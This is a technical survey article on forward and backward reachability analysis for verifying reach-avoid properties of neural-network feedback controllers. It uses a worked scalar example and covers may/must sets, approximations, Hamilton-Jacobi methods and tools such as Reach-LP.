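# Forward and backward reachability analysis for verifying reach-avoid specifications of neural-network-controlled systems

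## What a reach-avoid specification asks and how forward and backward analysis answer it

Reachability analysis computes which states a dynamical system can occupy, given where it starts and what may disturb it. Engineers use it to prove properties of all possible runs of a system, whereas simulation covers only the runs tried. One such property is a reach-avoid specification, which requires every trajectory from a given initial set to enter a goal set within a fixed number of steps and to stay out of an unsafe set (the avoid set) throughout those steps. For a car that parks itself, the goal set might contain the positions inside the bay, and the avoid set the positions in which the car touches a pillar.

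A neural network controls these systems. At each step, it maps the current state to a control input, such as a steering angle. The system then moves to a new state, and the process repeats. This arrangement is called a neural feedback system, a neural feedback loop or a neural network control system.

Forward analysis starts from the initial set and computes the states the system can reach. Backward analysis starts from the goal set or the avoid set and computes the states from which the system can reach that set. Most work on neural feedback systems uses forward analysis, partly because it is hard to work backward from a network's outputs to its inputs. Alternatives to reachability analysis include sampling, or falsification, and certificate functions. Falsification searches for a run that violates the specification, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris,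 Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding none guarantees nothing. Certificate functions (Lyapunov and barrier functions) do provide a proof but are often hard to construct.

### The system, and one small enough to work by hand

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, give a definition that serves both directions. A state is a list of n real numbers. Time runs in T steps of length δ, and T is the horizon. At each step the system moves from its state x to one of the states in

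next(x) = { x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)·δ : ε ∈ E }.

F(x) is what the system does by itself, such as a car rolling on at its present speed, u(x) is the network's contribution, and ε is a disturbance. The network is fully connected and feed-forward with ReLU activations, so each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The disturbance can take any value in the bounded set E, so next(x) is a set of states rather than a single state. These values have no assigned probabilities, and a proof must hold for all of them. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) similarly treats sensor and process noise as having known bounds and an unknown distribution.

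Four sets complete the description: the initial set I, the goal set G, the avoid set A and the operating domain D. The domain is the region over which the analyst wants to certify the system, and Akinwande and colleagues assume that the system stays inside it. Forward analysis hardly needs D, because the initial set already limits which states can follow. Backward analysis needs D because an obstacle alone does not limit which starting states are plausible. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of velocity. A vehicle at an absurdly high speed could hit the obstacle from very far away, so the backward set covers a huge range of positions unless the analyst rules out such speeds. The analysis would miss a trajectory that left D and then came back into the avoid set, so a backward proof depends on the assumption that this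 cannot happen.

One benchmark in the FABRIC paper illustrates realistic problem sizes. A simplified car has four state variables: two coordinates, a steering angle and a speed. It starts in a tiny box (the first coordinate is between 9.5 and 9.55, for instance) and has 50 steps of 0.2 seconds to reach a box around the point (2, 2) while avoiding a small square around the origin. The controllers have one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons. The paper gives an operating domain D that limits the speed to 1, but the car starts at about 1.5, which contradicts the requirement that the initial set I lie inside D. This is presumably a misprint, but if the domain really left out the initial states, a backward proof would be worthless.

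For working by hand, a system with one state variable and one neuron is enough:

next x = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1.

The controller halves every positive state and leaves negative states unchanged, and the disturbance then shifts the result by at most 0.1. The initial set is [2, 4], the goal set is [0, 1], the avoid set is [5, 6], the domain is [−10, 10] and the horizon is three steps.

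### Forward from the initial set

The forward reachable set R(X, t) is the set of all states that the system can occupy t steps after starting in X. Applying next repeatedly gives these sets, with R(X, 0) = X and R(X, t + 1) consisting of the successors of all states in R(X, t). The specification then splits into two conditions.

Reach: for every x in I there is a t in {0, …, T} with R({x}, t) ⊆ G.

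Avoid: for every t in {0, …, T}, R(I, t) ∩ A = ∅.

In the scalar system, halving turns [2, 4] into [1, 2], and the disturbance widens that to [0.9, 2.1]. The next two steps give [0.35, 1.15] and [0.075, 0.675]. The last interval lies inside [0, 1], so every trajectory is in the goal set at step 3. Neither the initial interval nor any of the three that follow intersects [5, 6]. A single forward pass therefore proves both the reach and avoid parts of the specification.

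In the reach condition, "for every x" comes before "there is a t", so each initial state can have its own arrival time. From x = 2, the system is certain to be in the goal set at step 2, where its possible states are [0.35, 0.65]. From x = 4, the interval at step 2 is [0.85, 1.15], and the system is not certain to be in the goal set until step 3. Everett and colleagues use a stricter condition that requires the whole forward set to lie in the goal set at the final step. They also let the avoid set change from step to step, as it would for a moving obstacle.

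Computing forward sets for I as a whole only tests whether all trajectories from I are in the target set at the same step. The condition allows different initial states to reach the target at different steps, but using that flexibility requires splitting I into pieces and computing forward sets for each piece separately.

### Backward from the goal and from the obstacle

In backward analysis, the analyst looks for a preimage, the set of states that lead into a given target set X. Because of the disturbance, there are two kinds of preimage, which Akinwande and colleagues define as follows, where next(y, t) is the set of states that the system can reach from y in exactly t steps.

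Must-set: must(X, t) = { y : next(y, t) ⊆ X }.

May-set: may(X, t) = { y : next(y, t) ∩ X ≠ ∅ }.

A state belongs to the must-set if every admissible disturbance takes it into the target, and to the may-set if at least one does. Someone who wants to prove arrival needs the must-set of the goal, since a state that arrives only when the disturbance is kind is no use. For proving safety the analyst needs the may-set of the avoid set, since a single unlucky disturbance is enough for a collision. The backward conditions are therefore

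Reach: there is a t in {0, …, T} with must(G, t) ⊇ I.

Avoid: for every t in {0, …, T}, may(A, t) ∩ I = ∅.

In the scalar system, a positive state y has the successors 0.5y − 0.1 to 0.5y + 0.1. All of them lie in [0, 1] if 0.5y − 0.1 ≥ 0 and 0.5y + 0.1 ≤ 1, which means 0.2 ≤ y ≤ 1.8. No negative state is certain to reach the goal in one step, because the controller does not move it and the disturbance can push it further down. The one-step must-set of the goal is therefore [0.2, 1.8]. Repeating the calculation with that interval as the target gives [0.6, 3.4], and a third round gives [1.4, 6.6]. The last interval contains [2, 4], so the reach property holds.

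The inequalities are looser for the avoid set, because 0.5y + e has to lie in [5, 6] only for some value of e. For a positive state y, this means 0.5y must lie between 4.9 and 6.1, so the one-step may-set is [9.8, 12.2]. Only [9.8, 10] lies inside the operating domain. Its predecessors begin at 19.4, outside the domain, so the backward search ends after one step. Neither [9.8, 10] nor the avoid set intersects [2, 4], so the avoid property also holds. Backward analysis therefore needed two computations with different kinds of set, whereas one forward pass was enough to check both properties.

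Using must-sets to check the avoid property can miss unsafe states. The one-step must-set of [5, 6] is [10.2, 11.8], which leaves out the state y = 10. From there the system moves to somewhere between 4.9 and 5.1, and any positive disturbance carries it into the avoid set. An initial set around 10 would therefore pass the test and still be unsafe. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a short paper that preceded the FABRIC one, contains this mistake in its definition, which gives a single preimage of the must kind for both properties. But the optimisation problem in the same paper lets the disturbance take whichever value brings the state into the target, so it bounds the may-set.

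Without a disturbance the distinction vanishes, because next(y) is a single state, which either lies in the target or does not. Rober and colleagues work in that setting and define one backprojection set, the set of states that the network steers into the target. They distinguish it from the backreachable set, which contains every state from which some admissible control would lead into the target, whether or not the network would choose that control. If the scalar system has no disturbance and its control may take any value between −3 and 0, the backreachable set of the goal is [0, 4], but the network steers only the states in [0, 2] into the goal. The backreachable set is useful because it depends only on the control limits, so one can compute it without analyzing the network, as *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) stresses.

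With exact sets, the forward and backward avoid conditions are equivalent. Both fail if some state in I can reach A in t steps, and both hold otherwise. The reach conditions are not equivalent, because the backward one requires the must-set for a single t to contain all of I, so trajectories from all initial states have to be in the goal set at the same step. The scalar system shows the difference when its goal is narrowed to [0.8, 1.2] and its only initial states are 2 and 4. From 2 the system is in the goal set at step 1, in [0.9, 1.1], and from 4 at step 2, in [0.85, 1.15], so the forward condition holds. The must-sets of this goal are [1.8, 2.2], [3.8, 4.2] and [7.8, 8.2]. None of them contains both states, so the backward condition fails even though the system reaches the goal from both. In principle, this can be repaired by taking the union of the must-sets over all t, which contains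 I exactly when the forward reach condition holds. The difference matters when the system passes through its goal set. It disappears when a system that has entered the goal set stays there until the end of the horizon, because every trajectory is then in the goal set at the last step. The scalar system behaves this way when it starts in [2, 4] and has three steps to reach [0, 1].

Each direction also provides information that the other does not. The forward set at step 3 shows that the goal could shrink to [0.075, 0.675] and the system would still reach it. The must-set shows that the initial set could grow to [1.4, 6.6], minus the states in [5, 6], which are unsafe before the first step. Everett and colleagues base the choice of direction on which of the two sets the user knows beforehand and which one changes often. A fixed obstacle and many possible starting points favor backward analysis,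 because one backward computation then covers all the starting points.

### Which approximations keep a proof sound

The scalar intervals are exact, but nobody can compute the exact sets in reasonable time for a network of realistic size, so every practical method approximates them. An outer approximation always contains the true set, and an inner approximation always lies inside it. Which one is valid in a proof depends on the test that follows.

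| To prove | Set to compute | Approximation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, forward | forward sets of I | outer | lies inside G |
| Avoid set never entered, forward | forward sets of I | outer | does not meet A |
| Goal reached, backward | must-set of G | inner | contains I |
| Avoid set never entered, backward | may-set of A | outer | does not meet I |

The same reasoning applies in each row. If a set that is too large fits inside the goal or misses the obstacle, so does the true set. The true set also contains the initial states whenever a set that is too small contains them. Errors from earlier steps don't invalidate this reasoning, because a larger target has a preimage at least as large. An outer may-set computed from another outer may-set is therefore still an outer approximation, and an inner must-set computed from another inner must-set is still an inner one.

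A proof is invalid if it uses the wrong kind of approximation. Suppose a tool returns [0, 2.2] as an outer approximation of the one-step must-set [0.2, 1.8]. The initial state 2 would pass the test for arrival after one step, although the disturbance can leave it at 1.1, outside the goal. Or suppose a tool returns [10, 12] as an inner approximation of the may-set [9.8, 12.2]. The state 9.9 would count as safe, although it can move to 5.05, inside the obstacle. Rober and colleagues conclude that the inner sets from the earlier work of Everett and colleagues suit goal checking but cannot guarantee safety, since they may miss states that reach the obstacle.

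An approximation of the right kind never produces a false proof, but it can prevent the analyst from proving a specification that holds. If an outer forward set overlaps the obstacle, the system may be unsafe, or the set may just be too big. The test does not distinguish these cases, and much of the research since 2021 has tried to make the second one rare by tightening the sets.

### How a tool computes the sets

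A forward set can quickly become too loose to prove arrival if the analysis ignores how the control depends on the state. On the initial set [2, 4], the scalar controller outputs values between −2 and −1. Suppose a tool keeps only these two ranges and discards which output belongs to which state. It must then allow for state 2 with control −2 and state 4 with control −1, so its forward set is [−0.1, 3.1] instead of the true [0.9, 2.1]. The next step gives [−1.75, 3.2]. The intervals keep growing, and the tool never proves arrival, although the system arrives in three steps. Everett and colleagues identify this flaw in methods that bound the control first and then apply its extremes at every state.

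Their remedy is linear relaxation. Over a given input region, an algorithm called CROWN computes two affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) that enclose the network's output π(x):

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α.

The bounds vary with the state, so a tool that uses them keeps much of the link between state and control. Their tightness depends on the input region. On [2, 4], ReLU(x) equals x and the relaxation is exact. On [−2, 4], the tightest linear upper bound is ⅔(x + 2), which gives 1.33 at x = 0, where the ReLU is 0. A large input region therefore gives loose bounds. This is a particular problem for backward analysis, which may have to start with the whole operating domain as its input region.

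After the relaxation, the tool can bound one forward step of a system with linear dynamics by solving linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solvers handle even large ones quickly. The tool maximises and minimises each coordinate of the next state over all current states and all controls between the two bounds, which gives the sides of a box that contains the forward set. For a backward step, it maximises and minimises each coordinate of the current state while requiring the next state to lie in the target.

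Relaxation also brings the may/must distinction back into systems that have no disturbance, because it replaces the exact control at each state with an interval of candidates. Rober and colleagues show that the states from which some candidate leads into the target form an outer approximation of the backprojection set, while those from which all candidates do so form an inner approximation.

A tool can also encode the network without any loss, as a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP: a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a standard encoding for a neuron y = max(x, 0) whose input lies between l < 0 and h > 0. It has one extra variable z, which is either 0 or 1, and the constraints

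y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ h·z, y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

The constraints force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. This encoding is exact, but the solver has to choose z for every neuron whose input can have either sign, and k such neurons give up to 2^k combinations. The program replaces curved terms in the dynamics, such as the cosine in the car's equations of motion, with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which introduce some error. In a backward MILP, the disturbance is another variable the solver can choose, so the program tests whether some disturbance leads into the target, which is the condition that defines the may-set. The must-set requires that every disturbance lead into the target. A plain minimisation over states and disturbances does not express this condition, so inner approximations need a different construction.

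Boxes add another error, which is absent from the scalar example because a one-dimensional box represents an interval exactly. For example, if a two-dimensional system rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step and the initial set is a square with sides of length 1, the true set remains a square of that size. An axis-aligned box around the rotated square has sides of about 1.41. The next step rotates this box rather than the square inside it, so the new box has sides of length 2. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has sides of length 16. This growth is called the wrapping effect. It occurs in both forward and backward analysis, and Rober and colleagues observe it in their backward boxes.

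Concrete analysis encloses the set in a box after every step. Symbolic analysis writes the constraints of several steps into one optimisation problem and encloses only the final set. In the turning example, a symbolic computation over all eight steps would return the unit square exactly. But the optimisation problem grows with every step, and in a MILP each step adds another copy of the network with all its binary variables. Akinwande and colleagues and Rober and colleagues both describe hybrids, in which a tool first computes a few concrete sets, which takes little compute, and then uses them as bounds for a symbolic computation over the same steps.

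## Forward and backward analysis before neural-network controllers

Researchers computed reachable sets in both directions well before they applied either method to neural networks, and they often said in passing that the two were equivalent. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Ian Mitchell (2007) worked out when this is true for continuous systems and for hybrid systems, in which continuous motion alternates with sudden jumps between modes. He assumes only that an initial state and an input signal together determine a single trajectory. The input can be a control that someone chooses or an outside disturbance.

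### Eight kinds of reachable set

A reach set, in Mitchell's terms, contains the states that trajectories occupy at exactly time t. A reach tube contains the states that they occupy at any time up to t. Both exist in a forward and a backward version, and in each version the input can make the result as large as possible (maximal) or as small as possible (minimal). This gives eight constructs. For a given set X, they contain the following states:

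| | Forward from X | Backward from X |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | states to which some input leads from some state in X | states from which some input leads into X |
| Minimal | states to which every input leads from some state in X | states from which every input leads into X |

If the input is a disturbance, the maximal backward set is the may-set of X and the minimal backward set is its must-set.

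A maximal tube is the union of the maximal sets at all times up to t. A minimal tube can be larger than the corresponding union, as one of Mitchell's examples shows. A point moves left along a line at a speed that the input can vary between 1 and 3, and the target is [−1, 0]. A state x belongs to the minimal backward set at time t if the slowest and fastest trajectories are both in the target at that time, which means 3t − 1 ≤ x ≤ t. No state satisfies this after t = 1/2, so the union of all the sets is [−1, 1/2]. The point never stops or turns round, so from any state further right it must eventually pass through the target, and the minimal tube [−1, t] keeps growing. The union is smaller because each minimal set requires all inputs to bring the point into the target at the same moment, whereas in the tube the arrival time can depend on the input.

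### Proving safety against every input, and finding a safe one

Mitchell proves that all four maximal constructs give the same answer when the input is a disturbance and the system must be safe for every possible disturbance. The forward and backward avoid conditions for an initial set I and an avoid set A are therefore equivalent for tubes as well as sets, in both continuous and hybrid systems.

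The two directions are no longer equivalent when the input is a control and the analyst wants to know whether some choice of it keeps the system safe. This question requires the minimal constructs, and only the minimal backward tube always answers it correctly. Every state in I has a safe input exactly when the minimal backward tube of A does not intersect I. Minimal backward sets can miss a failure. In the example above, if the avoid set is [−1, 0] and the initial set is [1, 2], no minimal backward set intersects [1, 2], although every trajectory from there passes through the avoid set.

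The minimal forward constructs give no information about whether a safe input exists. Mitchell demonstrates this with a point in the plane that moves right at speed 1, while the input steers it up or down at a speed of at most 1. The obstacle is a wall that begins at horizontal position 5 and spans heights −2 to 2. The initial set covers horizontal positions 0 to 2 and heights −4 to 4. The point can get around the wall from every starting state. From (2, 0), steering fully upward brings it to height 3 at position 5. But the minimal forward tube contains (5, 0), which is part of the wall, because every input brings some starting state there. Steering fully upward brings (2, −3) there, and steering fully downward brings (2, 3). From either of these states, the point could have avoided the wall by steering the other way.

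The opposite error occurs with a taller wall, from −4 to 4, and a shorter initial set, from −2 to 2. The point cannot clear the wall from (2, 0), but the minimal forward tube ends at position 4 and does not touch the wall. The minimal backward tube is correct in both cases. It extends left from the low wall only to position 3, which is outside the initial set, and from the tall wall to position 1, which is inside the initial set.

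In a neural feedback system, the network fixes the control, so the disturbance is the only remaining input. The result for safety against every input therefore applies to the avoid half of a reach-avoid specification. For the reach half, backward analysis uses the minimal tube of the goal. Mitchell's negative result concerns minimal forward sets, so it does not rule out a forward proof of arrival, which computes the maximal forward set and checks that it lies inside the goal.

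However, this check is stricter than arrival, as the moving point shows. If [−1, 0] is the goal, every trajectory from state 1 enters it, but the fastest leaves at time 2/3 and the slowest arrives at time 1, so they are never all inside at the same time. A test that requires all disturbances to bring the state into the goal at the same step would fail here, whether run forward or backward.

### Reversing time

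If a system can run in reverse, a forward algorithm can compute its backward sets, and vice versa. For a continuous system ż = f(z, u), where ż is the rate of change of the state, the reversed system is ż = −f(z, u). Mitchell proves that if the reversed system also has exactly one trajectory for each state and input, each forward construct of the original system equals the corresponding backward construct of the reversed one. This is harder for hybrid systems, because every jump also needs an inverse. A neural network generally has no inverse, so a discrete-time system that contains one may not meet Mitchell's condition.

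Mathematically, then, the direction of the algorithm often does not matter. Numerically, the direction of the set does. A computed trajectory that is off by a small amount δx at the start is off by about S(t)·δx at time t. The matrix S(t) starts as the identity and obeys

dS/dt = F·S,

where F is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the state. If F is constant, then S(t) = e^(Ft), and the part of the error that belongs to a real eigenvalue λ of F changes by the factor e^(λt). Reversing time replaces f with −f, so F becomes −F and λ becomes −λ. An eigenvalue of −3 shrinks errors to about a twentieth of their size in one unit of time going forward, and it enlarges them about twentyfold going backward.

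Systems that strongly magnify errors in forward time are hard to predict, and Mitchell notes that engineers rarely build deterministic models of them, except for chaotic systems. Contracting systems, in which neighboring trajectories draw together, are common. They are convenient for forward analysis, but backward analysis of them is likely to be ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the computation become large errors in the result. Running a forward algorithm on the reversed system does not help, because a contracting system expands when time is reversed.

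One of Mitchell's examples is a toggle circuit, a transistor circuit whose output signal has twice the period of its input. Earlier work had used forward reachability to show that a chain of these circuits works as a counter. With time scaled to suit the circuit's speed, the Jacobian has eigenvalues with real parts of about −1,000 or below. A backward error could therefore grow by a factor of e^1000 (roughly 10^434) or more over the short interval of one simulation, which is more than a standard double-precision number can hold. This factor is estimated from the eigenvalues along a simulated run, not measured in a backward computation.

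Jumps can have the same effect. The technical report models a block that rocks from side to side, and multiplies one state variable by a factor ρ each time the block changes sides. This factor works like a coefficient of restitution, close to 1 for a hard block that keeps rocking and close to 0 for a soft one that soon settles. Backward analysis multiplies by 1/ρ instead, so with ρ = 0.8 an error grows by a factor of 1.25 at each change of sides, or about ninefold after ten. With ρ = 0.001, it grows a thousandfold each time. The soft block settles upright after one or two rocks. An analyst might well want to compute backward which states end that way, but Mitchell warns that the quantitative results could be dubious.

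For positive states and no disturbance, the halving controller gives the scalar system x → 0.5x. Suppose the target is [0, 1] and a tool places its upper edge at 1.001. Each backward step doubles every state, so the error also doubles, growing from 0.001 to 1.024 after ten steps. Ten forward steps would instead shrink an error of 0.001 to about 0.000001.

The true backward set grows at the same rate, to [0, 1024], so the relative error stays at 0.1%. The absolute error still matters because the initial set does not grow. After ten steps, the tool wrongly includes every state between 1,024 and 1,025.024. With more variables, the relative error can also grow. Suppose a second variable y stays constant while x halves, and the target is the line segment with x = 0 and y between 0 and 1. The true backward set is the same segment at every step. If a tool widens the target by 0.001 in the x direction,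 its backward set is 1.024 wide after ten steps and has an area of about 1, although the true set has zero area.

### Errors in guaranteed enclosures

Rounding can put the computed edge of a set on either side of the true one. Mitchell's April 2007 slides identify another error that the dynamics can magnify, which comes from replacing the true set with a larger, simpler one, as concrete analysis does at every step.

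Mitchell does not draw this conclusion, but one can infer that if errors can only enlarge a may-set, ill-conditioning magnifies them and adds excess volume without making the proof wrong. For an inner approximation of a must-set, the magnified errors remove volume instead. Both inferences assume that the tool also rounds its arithmetic in the safe direction, since ordinary rounding could still move an edge the wrong way.

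Backward sets of obstacles will probably be hard to keep tight under a controller that pulls the system strongly toward its goal, since such a controller tends to make trajectories contract. Proofs that the system reaches its goal should be less affected. Contraction enlarges the true must-set at every backward step, so an inner approximation can omit much of that set and still contain the initial set.

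### Following trajectories or filling a grid

Before 2007, the choice of direction also depended on how a method represented sets. Lagrangian methods store a shape, such as a polytope or an ellipsoid, and move it along with the trajectories. Eulerian methods compute a value at each point of a fixed grid in the state space. Researchers usually described Lagrangian methods as forward and Eulerian methods as backward.

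A box in 100 dimensions takes 200 numbers to store. A grid with 51 points along each axis has about 6.8 million points in four dimensions and 17.6 billion in six, or about 70 gigabytes at four bytes per value. In 2007, Mitchell could cite Lagrangian results for systems with hundreds of dimensions, while nobody had demonstrated Eulerian methods much beyond four. However, Eulerian theory applied directly to nonlinear systems, whereas Lagrangian theory often started from linear dynamics. Most Eulerian methods could also handle inputs that shrink the set.

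Lagrangian methods can also run backward. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) presents Lagrangian algorithms for computing both minimal and maximal backward reachable sets. They handle well over a hundred state variables within seconds, and their running time grows polynomially with the dimension. But they require linear dynamics, and a system with a ReLU network in the loop is generally not linear.

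### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The best-known Eulerian method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game. It starts from a function ℓ(x) that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it, such as the signed distance to the set's edge. In the discrete-time form that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use, the computation starts at the last step K with V(x, K) = ℓ(x) and works backward:

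V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) }.

Here f gives the next state for control u and disturbance d. V(x, k) is the smallest margin to the unsafe set from step k onward under the best control and the worst disturbance. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward tube. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which the classical solvers solve on a grid.

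These solvers have become much faster, but the dimension they can handle has risen little. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, still named exponential scaling with the number of state variables as the main challenge. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, reported a solver that is about ten times as fast as earlier toolboxes and can handle somewhat higher dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, measured a solution time of 9 milliseconds for a three-dimensional aircraft pursuit problem on one workstation graphics card. A four-dimensional problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51. Robots can therefore recompute a tube while they move, whereas earlier work typically spent minutes to hours computing it beforehand. Weekly and Bayen add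 that the exponential scaling is unchanged and recommend other methods above four dimensions.

A grid solution converges to the true tube as the grid becomes finer, but at any given resolution it is not guaranteed to enclose the tube. On the four-dimensional problems, switching from double to single precision alone changed the classification of up to 0.1% of the cells. Weekly and Bayen advise treating the edge of the tube as a band of uncertainty.

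Learned methods avoid the grid by training a neural network to represent V. They scale to far higher dimensions but give weaker guarantees. DeepReach, a widely used method from 2021, trains the network to satisfy the differential equation and penalises deviations equally in both directions. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that the learned value can then lie above the true one, so that unsafe states count as safe. Their version pushes the deviation toward the safe side, and in tests with 3 to 13 state variables it misclassified fewer unsafe states than the methods they compared it with. They also prove that if the deviation exceeds zero by at most δ everywhere, the set of states whose learned value is at most δT contains the true tube, where T is the horizon. Finitely many samples cannot establish that this bound holds everywhere, so in practice the guarantee is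 only probabilistic.

The highest-dimensional results come from a benchmark network whose dynamics decompose into simple parts, so learned value functions can be compared with the true solution. Feng and colleagues trained value functions for this network with up to 80 state variables. In 80 dimensions, their function classified about 2.1% of the failing states as successful. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a 40-dimensional system from the same family and found that volume-based measures can fail to reveal errors at the edge of the set, where safety decisions depend on accuracy.

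Feng and colleagues also verify their learned sets statistically. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the learned function labeled 3.73% of the state space as safe. The verification identified a subset covering 3.65% in which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of the states lead to a violation, whereas a reach-avoid proof allows no violations. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), by contrast, obtains sound outer and inner approximations from a learned value function. It uses a solver to search the whole domain for a point where the error exceeds a chosen bound, and it acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation.

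### Some safe control or one fixed network

Because the recursion takes a maximum over u, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually determines whether some control can keep the system safe. Verifying a neural feedback system requires knowing what the network's own control does. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a method for robots whose perception networks may come under attack, describes the value function in terms of whether a safe control exists and uses separate affine bounds to describe what a fixed network can output.

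Suppose the halving controller operates without disturbance, the avoid set is [5, 6], and the limits allow any control between −6 and 0. From state 11, a control of 0 is safe because it leaves the system where it is, but the network applies −5.5 and moves the system to 5.5, inside the avoid set. Over one step, the Hamilton-Jacobi tube is just [5, 6], because a control of 0 keeps the system safe from every other state. The states that are already in the avoid set, or from which the network enters it, are [5, 6] and [10, 12]. The backreachable set is [5, 12]. If the smallest of these sets does not overlap the initial set, a safe controller exists, but the network may still be unsafe. The network and every other controller within the limits are safe if the largest set does not overlap the initial set.

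When there is a disturbance, the order in which the control and the disturbance are chosen also matters. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a state belongs to the reach-avoid tube if some control works for every disturbance. Feng and colleagues require that each disturbance have some control that works against it. Read literally, the first definition needs one control signal that succeeds against all disturbances, while the second lets the control depend on the whole disturbance, including its future. Mitchell mentions a common compromise, nonanticipative strategies, in which one player may react to the other's past actions but not its future ones. With a fixed network, the order no longer matters, because the control depends only on the current state.

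Hamilton-Jacobi methods can also analyze a fixed controller. Substituting the controller's output for u removes the maximum from the recursion and leaves only the worst case over disturbances. Solving the recursion on a grid is still practical only in low dimensions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) instead trains a value network for the closed-loop system under a given controller and tries to certify the resulting safe set with a MILP. The paper uses a neural model of the closed-loop dynamics learned from samples, so applying the certificate to the real system requires a separate bound on the model's error.

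## How forward analysis became the standard method for neural-network controllers

Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion for a fixed network is practical only in low dimensions, so researchers needed another way to verify systems with six or twelve state variables. From about 2019, they built one by connecting two existing kinds of software, both of which worked forward.

### Why the forward direction suited the existing tools

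Reachability tools such as Flow* and CORA could already propagate a set of states through nonlinear dynamics, but, as Everett and colleagues point out, these tools did not account for a neural network that chooses the control. Network verifiers took a set of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of an image, and computed a set containing every output the network could produce. Applied to a controller, a verifier can turn the current set of states into a set of controls. A reachability tool can then use both sets to compute a set of next states, which goes back into the verifier for the next step.

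Pushing a set backward through the network is harder, which Everett and colleagues attribute to both the nonlinearities and the dimensions of the weight matrices. A ReLU sends every negative number to 0, so the inputs that give an output in [0, 1] are all the numbers up to 1, an unbounded set. The first layer of a car controller may turn four state variables into 500 weighted sums, so its weight matrix is not square and has no inverse.

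Forward analysis also gives the verifier a small input region. In the simplified-car benchmark, the initial positions span only 0.05 in each direction. When Akinwande and colleagues encoded its 500-neuron controller for their work on polyhedral enclosures, only five neurons had inputs that could take either sign. The others were switched off or linear over the whole region, so they added almost no work for the solver.

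The two kinds of software have since come to overlap. CORA now verifies networks both on their own and inside a control loop, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The verifier α,β-CROWN, which is also the basis of the closed-loop tool CROWN-Reach, came first among the 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). NNV and CORA, which also analyze closed loops, came fifth and sixth.

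### One step by propagation

Most forward tools are propagation-based: they pass a set through the network and the dynamics in some simplified representation. One such representation is the zonotope, which describes a set as a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a symbol that can take any value between −1 and 1. Suppose the scalar system with the halving controller can be anywhere in [−2, 4]. As a zonotope, this is

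x = 1 + 3a, with a in [−1, 1].

The controller applies −0.5·ReLU(x), which is not linear on this interval. But ReLU(x) lies between ⅔x and ⅔(x + 2) everywhere on it, so the tool can replace it with the middle of that band and a new symbol c for the error:

ReLU(x) = ⅔x + ⅔ + ⅔c = 4/3 + 2a + ⅔c.

With another symbol b for the disturbance, the next state is

x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.1b = 1/3 + 2a − c/3 + 0.1b,

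which ranges from −2.1 to about 2.77. The true set is [−2.1, 2.1]. A tool that bounded the state and the control separately would get [−4.1, 4.1]. The zonotope does better because a appears in both the state and the control, so part of the variation cancels. The symbol also survives into the next step, and the tool can go on using the link. The price is that every uncertain neuron and every disturbance adds a symbol, and a tool that merges symbols to keep their number down loses precision.

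Other tools use richer representations. POLAR uses Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error, for both the network and the dynamics. ReachNN approximates the network with Bernstein polynomials. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of symbols such as a² or ab and can therefore describe curved, non-convex sets.

Verisig, from 2019, took a less obvious route and turned the network itself into dynamics. For a sigmoid activation s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the function g(t) = s(tz) obeys

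dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2.

Integrating this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 gives s(z). The controller and the system it controls then form a single hybrid system, which an existing reachability tool can analyze. Akinwande and colleagues class such hybrid-system models as combinatorial methods, but Verisig also propagates sets forward.

The tools also differ in how closely they tie the network to the dynamics. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that ReachNN, POLAR and CORA put both into one representation. This keeps the two linked but limits the network analysis to techniques designed for control systems. CROWN-Reach and immrax analyze the network and the dynamics separately. They handle larger networks but have to translate between two representations.

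### The linear-program step of Reach-LP

Reach-LP, the 2021 method of Everett and colleagues, uses the linear relaxation that CROWN computes. With exact measurements, the system is

x′ = Ax + Bu + c + ω, with u = π(x),

where x′ is the next state, c is a known input and ω is a bounded disturbance. The tool picks a direction, given by a row vector a, and looks for the largest value that a·x′ can take when x lies in the current set X. Choosing a to be each coordinate direction in turn gives the sides of a box, and adding other directions gives a polytope that fits more closely.

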